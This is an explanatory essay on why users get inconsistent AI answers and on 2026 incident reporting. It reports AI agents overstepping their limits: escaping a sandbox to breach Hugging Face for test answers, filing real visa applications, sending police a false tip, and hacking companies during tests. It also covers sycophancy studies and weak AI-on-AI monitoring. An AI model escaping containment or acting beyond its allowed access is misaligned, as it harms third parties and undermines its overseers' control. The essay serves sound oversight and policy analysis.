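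The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a message went to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. This concentrated the harm on fewer people. Suppose each user sends 100 messages, in five conversations of 20, and 0.8% of messages go to the wrong servers. If each message were routed separately, about 55% of users would get at least one bad answer, and most of those would get only one. If whole conversations stayed on one server, only about 4% of users would get any bad answers, but they would typically get 20 in a row.

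Anthropic introduced the other two faults on August 25 and 26. A wrong setting on some servers made the models occasionally pick words that should have been very unlikely, so someone asking in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. New code for choosing words also exposed an old bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. The bug sometimes excluded the most likely word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, but Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behavior could change when engineers switched on debugging tools.

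These differences explain why the complaints conflicted. One user saw foreign characters, another got broken code, and many had no problem. The reports looked like random variation and did not point to any single cause.

Anthropic normally runs automated tests on a change and releases it to a small group of users first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company admitted that it had relied too much on noisy tests, whose results vary even when nothing is wrong. It also planned to test continuously on the servers that customers use, since a test that bypasses the faulty routing can't detect it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes programmer Mike Hearn, who thought the company should also have had more unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately.

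Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, after complaints became frequent and persistent. It corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after the fault began, and finished applying the fix everywhere two weeks later. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. OpenAI had taken only about five days to notice and roll back the flattering version of GPT-4o, whose fault was visible to a much larger share of its users.

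### Similar faults since then

Complaints about Codex increased after OpenAI launched the GPT-5-Codex model in September 2025, although OpenAI saw no immediate sign of trouble in its own use or its main product statistics. It investigated and found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A separate bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

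That investigation missed at least one fault. Programs that Codex started did not always get the same settings as programs the user started. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer named Fitch, traced the fault to a version of Codex that OpenAI released on October 1, and reported the cause 99 days later. Fitch found that the fault occurred only in the public version, on computers set up in certain ways, and produced no obvious error message.

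Anthropic had another series of faults in the spring of 2026, again with three causes. From March 4 to April 7, it reduced how much Claude Code thought by default before answering. From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's record of its own reasoning in any session idle for more than an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, Anthropic added the instruction to write shorter answers. Each change affected a different group on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

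Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports speculation among users that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to save money or computing power. The company denied this and pointed to the change in default thinking, which was only part of the explanation. After Anthropic published a fuller account, Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. Users were right that something was wrong, but apparently mistaken about the motive.

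Anthropic's staff had not seen the memory bug partly because two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic then decided to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public. OpenAI's Codex team had published a similar remedy six months earlier, after moving all the company's employees to the setup customers used.

### How answers change with the person asking

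Users can also get different answers when nothing has broken, because models adapt to what they know about a person. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking six models four questions about quitting smoking. Each question opened with one of 12 self-descriptions, such as a 16-year-old student or a 40-year-old lung specialist. They ran every combination five times with a system prompt requiring certain facts and five times without it, for a total of 2,880 answers.

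Without the special prompt, every model named prescription drugs for quitting less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to people aged 40 or 68. Some of this difference may be appropriate, because US regulators have not approved these drugs for adolescents. Five of the six models also gave experts less information than novices, which is harder to justify. Claude Sonnet covered an average of 4.2 of seven basic facts for novices and 2.7 for self-described experts. A lung specialist can probably do without the missing facts, but someone who has exaggerated their knowledge may need them.

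The special prompt narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults by 25 to 62 points. But with it, some models gave more facts in total and others gave fewer, so a company would have to test such a prompt on each model. The study can't show which part of a self-description mattered, because the imaginary users differed in occupation and smoking history as well as in age and expertise.

A user's history can make a model more agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks and send an average of 90 messages each. The team then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, sometimes including a student's conversations or a memory profile based on them. Another model judged whether the advice suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

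Excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini when the models had a memory profile. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a user profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 0.3 to 21 percentage points. Adding a long analytical conversation with no personal content slightly reduced inappropriate agreement on average. Personal content therefore seems to matter more than length, although Jain and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even after invented conversations unrelated to the user. A developer that tests a model only in new conversations without memory could miss much of this behavior.

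Other studies disagree about how much a user's identity matters, probably because they asked different kinds of questions:

- *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that two models, Llama3 and Qwen3, gave significantly different answers to users of different ethnicity or gender. In some applications this happened on more than half of the questions.
- *Who's Asking?* (2025) found models withholding facts they gave to other people. One refused a factual question about Parkinson's disease from a retiree because it assumed the person wanted medical advice.
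- *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found no refusals for any of eight identity groups, though the models' tone and caution varied when they gave career advice.

Differences between languages are harder to interpret. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that researchers can confuse consistency with accuracy. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Swahili, its answers can match on at most 70% of them. The study therefore accounts for whether both, one or neither of the answers was correct when it compares methods. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) adds that different answers are not always errors, because health systems and treatment expectations vary. Someone who asks in Japanese where to buy a medicine may need a different answer from someone who asks in English.

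### The same mistakes in different models

Although users get different answers, the errors behind them are often the same. This is partly because many people use copies of one model, and partly because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. In a collection of answers from 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a collection from 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

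Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had different designs, which suggests the problem may grow as models improve. But part of the agreement has less worrying explanations. Some wrong answers are plausible enough that people often choose them too, so models should agree more often than they would by choosing at random. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, good models may all choose the correct one and appear to share a mistake.

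*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Fifteen independent models that were each right 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote.

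*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for effective sample size, the three models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The comparison with people is uncertain, because the human figures come from other research and the correlation depends on the questions. Two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance will make the same error whatever happens, even if they have nothing else in common.

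Shared mistakes weaken two common safeguards. A user who distrusts an answer may ask another company's model, which could repeat the error. Companies also use models to grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that these graders tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

The team also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants for a job. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly selected language model, around 20% got none. Every firm may have had good reason to reject some of those people, but an applicant whom the models misjudged would have had few other firms to apply to.

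### A fault that strikes one user in 10,000

Providers often describe a problem by its average rate, but the same average can describe very different problems. Suppose a service has 10 million users who each make 20 requests a month. A concentrated fault affects one user in 10,000 and spoils half of that person's requests. A spread-out fault can affect anyone and spoils one request in 20,000. Both spoil one request in 20,000 on average:

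| | Concentrated fault | Spread-out fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures a month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Users at risk | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Users with two or more failures in a month | almost all 1,000 | about 5 |
| Chance that trying again also fails | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Chance that 1,000 tests from one ordinary account find the fault | 1 in 10,000 | about 5% |

Which fault is worse depends on how much harm a single failure does. If a failure is only a nuisance, the concentrated fault is probably worse, because a shop that gets half its invoices wrong may lose its customers. If a single failure can kill, the spread-out fault is worse, because it could kill nearly 10,000 people in a month, while the concentrated fault could kill at most 1,000.

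When a fault is concentrated in a few users, they soon know that something is wrong, but nearly everyone they ask will say that the product works. Users probably forget a fault that is spread across many people, because each of them sees only a single odd answer.

The remedies also differ. When a fault is spread across users, the provider can improve the model or have it attempt each task twice and compare the results. A second attempt helps much less when the fault is concentrated in certain users, so the provider has to find what those users have in common, such as a language, a server or a saved note, and correct that. The 737 MAX's software fault was concentrated, because it was an immediate danger only on aircraft with a bad sensor reading.

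A deliberate restriction in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also mostly affected a small group of users. When the company released the model in June 2026, it secretly weakened answers to requests about building leading AI systems. According to the system card, quoted by Willison (2026), this would affect an estimated 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations used Claude as much as the average customer, at least 30% of their requests might have got weaker answers. The share would have been lower if they were heavier users, which they may well have been.

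The 319-page system card disclosed the restriction, but users could not see when it applied to them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes a strong backlash from researchers. A day after the release, Anthropic apologized and decided to make the restriction visible. According to a statement reproduced by Willison, the company had hidden it because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses. Anthropic would now openly switch affected requests to an older model.

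### What users and providers can see

A pilot can usually recognize an abnormal flight, and NASA's engineers saw the damage on every Shuttle that landed, though they misjudged it. An AI user sees a small, private sample of the model's behavior and often can't tell a fault from ordinary variation.

Suppose a programming agent normally fails on 10% of tasks, and a fault raises this to 20% for some users. An affected user who gives it 20 tasks would see about four failures on average, but about 13% of unaffected users would see at least four by chance. Most affected users therefore can't be confident that anything is wrong, and many of the users who complain will just have been unlucky.

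Confidential reporting is less useful for AI than for aviation because one AI model behaves differently for different users. This variation also weakens the comparison with the Shuttle. Shuttle engineers could discuss the same photographs, but the evidence of an AI fault may be scattered among thousands of people who never meet.

A provider can bring this evidence together because it usually has logs of the exchanges on its own service, but the fault may be hard to detect in the overall failure rate. If the fault affects 0.8% of tasks, that rate rises only from 10% to 10.08%. The provider would need more than half a million tasks for this increase to be twice the typical random error, and normal changes in how people use the product could still hide it. If the provider instead compares one group of servers with another, about 100 tasks from the faulty group would usually be enough to raise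 suspicion.

OpenAI's Codex team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and began sorting through more than 100 reports a day. The team also trained statistical models to see whether users were more likely to leave after using particular hardware or software versions. This analysis helped confirm that some older machines were slightly worse.

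Logs can also reveal habits that no single user would notice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Anthropic thinks people examine plans more carefully, which is plausible, but the requests may also be more acceptable than the plans.

Average figures can hide the users who have the worst experience. OpenAI warns on its status page *Some users may encounter issues with GPT-5.4-C model in Codex* (2026) that it reports availability across all its customers and that individual experience may vary.

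Privacy limits how closely staff can examine the logs. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's rules restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported. The company explained that this protected users but kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user who reports a bad answer therefore alerts the company to the problem and makes it easier to investigate. Some business customers arrange for providers not to keep their conversations.

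The volume of conversations is another limit. At the mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, OpenAI would need more than five million reviewers, each reading one message a minute for eight hours, to read everything. Providers therefore have to rely on random samples, user reports and automated graders. A random sample of 10,000 requests would probably contain no examples of the concentrated fault, and a grader may miss an error it would have made itself.

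Outsiders usually can't check what a provider finds in its logs. Anthropic has tried giving some outside researchers access to data about how people use its models. The researchers chose their own questions and could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic could review their work only to protect privacy and confidential information, prevent misuse and check accuracy. But it controlled which data they received, so they could not look for faults in records it had left out.

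## Reports of AI incidents and the systems that collect them

In 2026, agents made by several AI companies accessed computer systems without permission, and some sent false or incomplete information to government offices. In many cases only the developer had a full record of what its agent had done. Others learned of an incident if the victim noticed it or if someone with access to the record published it.

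### What happened in 2026

The best-known case is the breach of Hugging Face, which runs a public library of AI models and data. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with some safeguards turned off. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test, apparently without being told to. They reached some internal datasets and credentials, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

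The victim therefore told the public before the developer did. Arnold and Llerena listed many questions that OpenAI's first account left open, including how it had detected the breach, how long that took, and whether anything similar had happened before. OpenAI also notified the European Union. It later published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research institute GovAI, says that such voluntary investigations provided useful lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

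GovAI also mentions AI agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It says the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators.

In October, Anthropic disclosed several more incidents from its own testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model was supposed to practice on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic told the State Department on October 8, about five months after the first application. The report it published the next day did not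 name the affected systems, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

In July, an Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Hoefer reports that the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay.

Other companies were also slow to disclose incidents. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologized. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

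Hugging Face could detect a break-in because companies watch for intruders. An incomplete visa application or a false tip looks much like what government offices receive from people every day, so the recipients had little reason to suspect an AI. Only the developer was likely to catch these cases, and it had to search for them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that after the Hugging Face breach, the industry quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes could have happened over the summer. That is a guess, but even hundreds would mean that the public knows about only a small fraction of them.

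### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report.

The reason is how the law defines an incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The breach injured nobody. The fourth requires that a model deceived its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

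The breach probably did not meet all of these conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment, not to see whether the agents would attack a real company, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to show, because the breach did limited financial damage and did not come close to causing mass injury.

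Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a company report only if it already knows whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown, but officials need reports to find these things out. A threshold based on harm also leaves out near misses, such as the one a United crew had before TWA Flight 514 crashed.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. Even an incident that did would produce little information, because the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. New York has also created an agency to monitor incidents and enforce its law, which covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang think the state should also consider how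 independently an agent acts, what tools it has and where people use it.

The EU's AI Act applies more widely. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, violations of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious damage to property. According to Fischer and Presta, it therefore arguably did not cover the Hugging Face breach either. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the breach anyway. The AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, which showed that it will ask for more than a company volunteers.

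Criminal law does not cover many of these cases either. The main US law against hacking applies only to someone who intended to access a computer without permission, and often nobody had asked the agent to do so.

### Federal guidance and the steps since

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and testing. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

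The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition appears to fit the visa applications and the long-running OpenAI model that kept working around restrictions until the company paused it. The definition does not cover an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. An agent could cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorized payment.

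The guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This is narrower than the usual meaning in aviation. An airline safety analyst might call the visa applications near misses because they did no known harm, but under the guidance they would be incidents. Anyone who compares the numbers of incidents and near misses, as aviation analysts do, will need to allow for this difference.

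The agencies advise companies to set their own criteria for incidents and near misses, and they leave a shared severity scale for later work. Two companies could therefore count different numbers of near misses in the same log, as happened with counts of close encounters near Reagan National Airport.

Under the guidance, a company that has had an incident should also keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, look for the root cause, and strengthen its controls before letting agents resume work. The agencies warn against relying only on AI to watch other AI. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because their tests produce more data than people can read. This reliance is a weakness if the monitor and the agent tend to make the same mistakes.

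It is not yet clear to what extent reporting will remain voluntary. A week before the guidance came out, the White House's AI task force said AI companies must disclose and remedy incidents, and called this a national security obligation. But its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, Aydogan reports. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the reporting process.

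The task force met again on November 12. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that members discussed standards for how developers report incidents and how banks, energy companies and emergency services could disclose AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences. They adopted no rule. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's news page, goes further, saying that the task force urged agencies to limit AI companies' liability for at least 12 months if they report critical incidents. The Reuters account does not support this. Even if Emergent's account is right, advice to federal agencies would not stop a state or a private company from suing.

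NIST is preparing to revise its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a workshop that drew more than 400 participants. It lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for further work. An older law that protects companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats is due to expire on December 11, 2026.

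Congress has not passed a reporting law for AI. In November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks and would impose civil penalties for violations. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a December 2 hearing at which Morgan Plummer, of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called for mandatory reports of serious incidents. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to know first where existing laws fall short. He also warned that if a law takes two or three years to develop, the technology may look entirely different by the time the law takes effect.

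### Proposals for collecting reports

The AI industry's main proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is separate from the SAFE AI Act. A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted it for the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 120 organizations back the proposal, according to a summary of Axios' *Tech giants are pushing for a new AI agent incident reporting framework*. Participants, including AI developers, cloud providers and operators of critical infrastructure, would report events such as data breaches, unauthorized access, and agents that keep probing a target after suspicion arises.

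In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, compares the exchange with NASA's reporting system. Accascina once clipped the edge of the controlled airspace around a busy airport because another radio call had blocked part of a controller's message, making an instruction to stay out sound like permission to enter. Accascina was willing to report this because NASA could not punish pilots and had no commercial interest in the outcome. The exchange has no equivalent of NASA. Its members are mostly the organizations whose systems might fail, and governments would take part only as observers.

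Writing in CircleID, Accascina also worries that companies deciding which findings to publish will confuse danger to the public with damage to their own reputations. Accascina would keep reports confidential and publish the lessons, with narrow exceptions that someone else can review. Otherwise, the many people who build AI outside the exchange would repeat mistakes its members already understand.

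GovAI's brief is aimed at lawmakers instead. It has seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and use inside the company.
3. Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbors, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly.
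7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these respond to the events of 2026. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public did not learn whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward five days later. A reliable way to identify the sender would also have helped the State Department and the Philadelphia police.

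Arnold and Llerena propose a lighter form of reporting for most events. A company would send a brief notice at once and a fuller account after it had dealt with the problem. It could report less urgent events periodically, combining details so that no single report exposes the company. This would suit AI better than a fixed list of harms, because regulators could change what they ask for as they learn which events matter. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) goes further by proposing that a government agency have the power to coordinate emergency containment and obtain the information needed to investigate the cause.

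*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines, dams and pesticides. It describes each system by seven features: its goal, who reports and who receives the reports, the type of incident, how close the incident came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report.

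The most important choice in designing an incident reporting system is whether it should help people learn from failures or hold someone accountable for them. Few systems do both, because people who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer information. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need a separate system for each goal. Aviation already separates the two, with NASA collecting the reports and the FAA enforcing the rules.

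Aviation's experience suggests that a single reporting channel is rarely enough. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's systems. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic control staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also filed. AI incidents probably need even more channels, because the developer may know what the agent did while only a customer or a stranger knows what damage it caused.

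Public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from news stories and volunteers. Wei and Heim think these databases are a good start but often lack the details needed to learn from a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) shows that several groups wanted a national database even before the 2026 breaches.

| | Airlines | EU AI Act | Shared AI Findings Exchange | GovAI's recommendations |
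| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, as individuals | Developers of the most powerful models | Member organizations | Developers of the most powerful models |
| Who receives reports | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | The AI Office, which also enforces the law | The exchange, with governments as observers | Government authorities |
| Protection from punishment | Confidentiality and limited immunity | The receiver is also the enforcer | A private body cannot grant immunity | A trial of safe harbors |
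| Near misses | Yes | Mostly outside the definition | Some, such as repeated probing of a target | Yes |
| Independent investigation | NTSB, after accidents | Not required | No public investigator | Required for serious cases |
| Public lessons | Open database and newsletter | No duty to share them across the industry | Some findings, subject to safety limits | Shared across the industry |

The recommendations come closest to what airlines have, but no government has adopted all of them. They also depend on developers finding incidents.

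### Who can see an incident

NASA's reporting system is voluntary, but pilots know that other people may see their mistakes. If a plane flies at the wrong altitude, a controller can see it on radar whether or not the pilot files a report. Justin Flores raised this point in a comment on CircleID's article and doubted that an oversight body could have much leverage over AI companies if it relies on them to volunteer the evidence. By this account, Anthropic did not examine its own logs for such incidents until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

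A company has more reason to report an incident when others are likely to discover it. Suppose a company finds an incident that nobody else knows about. Reporting it would cost $15 million in legal fees and lost business. Staying silent carries a 20% chance of discovery, which would cost $50 million. The expected cost of silence is $10 million, so a company that cares only about money says nothing. If the chance of discovery rises above 30%, reporting becomes cheaper. A safe harbor that cuts the cost of reporting below $10 million would have the same effect. Pilots have both reasons to report, because radar may catch them and a report protects them.

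AI companies have one advantage over airlines, because a log can show each step an agent took, while a radar track shows only where a plane went. The remedy may therefore be to let outsiders inspect the logs rather than to build an equivalent of radar. But access alone is not enough, since the FAA had years of tracking data on the close encounters near Reagan National and did not act on it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see what the model does on other people's machines, so there may be no central record of its behavior. Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that models with published weights could power a self-spreading program that changes its strategy as it moves from device to device. Reports of such incidents would have to come from whoever runs the model, the companies that host it or the victims.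 Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover everyone involved in deploying a model.

Ordinary users can contribute less to incident reporting than pilots do, because they often cannot tell a faulty answer from normal variation. AI agents' actions leave more evidence outside the conversation, such as a message or a changed file, but the person affected may not know that an AI was responsible.

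### Protecting pilots and protecting companies

NASA's system protects individuals. A pilot who reports a mistake may avoid a license suspension, but the airline keeps its legal duties, and passengers can still sue after a crash. Pilots are also on the plane, so they have a strong reason to be careful whatever the rules on punishment. An AI company bears only part of the harm its agents do to other people, and it has far more control over the conditions than a pilot does. According to Johnson, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the December hearing that the Hugging Face incident and others like it trace back to people who designed the sandboxes, set the objectives and supervised the runs. Chilson thinks the law can hold them responsible if they were careless.

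The closest AI equivalent to a pilot is an employee of an AI company. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) considers NIST a possible trusted recipient of confidential reports, and recommends protection from retaliation for employees who report credible dangers. An engineer whose manager has ignored a warning has more to fear from the company than from the government. Because this protection covers only the engineer, it is unlikely to excuse the company.

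Airlines also have some protection. An airline that discloses its own violation before the FAA learns of it, and fixes the cause, can usually avoid a fine. But the FAA also inspects airlines and can ground them. No US agency has comparable powers over AI developers, so a government that copied only the leniency would leave out the enforcement that accompanies it in aviation.

Supporters of a safe harbor argue that without one, companies will write reports to limit their legal liability. Hoefer notes that a candid report shows what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. An essay by the AI Incident Database, one of the public collections, adds that product liability may discourage companies from collecting incident reports at all. Many companies instead record user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes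 without calling anything a harm. Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting remains voluntary, companies that explain their failures attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

A government can also ask companies for something in return for immunity. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that companies could earn through outside audits and disclosure, in contrast to the "stick" of lawsuits. A company that accepts regular audits has less control over what outsiders find, so the public learns more than the company's own version of events.

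Opponents reply that responsibility gives companies a reason to prevent incidents. Representative Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said at the hearing that companies cannot call their models too strong to control if they leave gaps in their own systems. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar point in September, telling AI companies "we cannot absolve you of responsibility". A safe harbor would also hurt victims if it stopped them from recovering their costs. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test and no say in how OpenAI ran it.

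The current legal situation weakens the case for broad immunity. AI companies have so far faced few legal consequences for what their agents did, and the hacking law may not apply to them, so fear of punishment can explain only part of their slowness to report incidents. Anthropic did not notice the false police tip for about two months, so a promise of immunity would not have led it to report the tip during that time. OpenAI, by contrast, knew about the Australian portal incident but delayed reporting it. It later said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

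A narrower safe harbor could keep most of the benefit. Regulators could agree not to use a report filed promptly as evidence for a fine. Victims could still sue, and investigators could still use evidence from other sources. The protection would not cover deliberate violations or serious harm, much as a pilot's immunity does not cover crimes or accidents. It would also need a deadline. Pilots have ten days to report, a limit OpenAI would have missed when it said nothing to Australia for a month.
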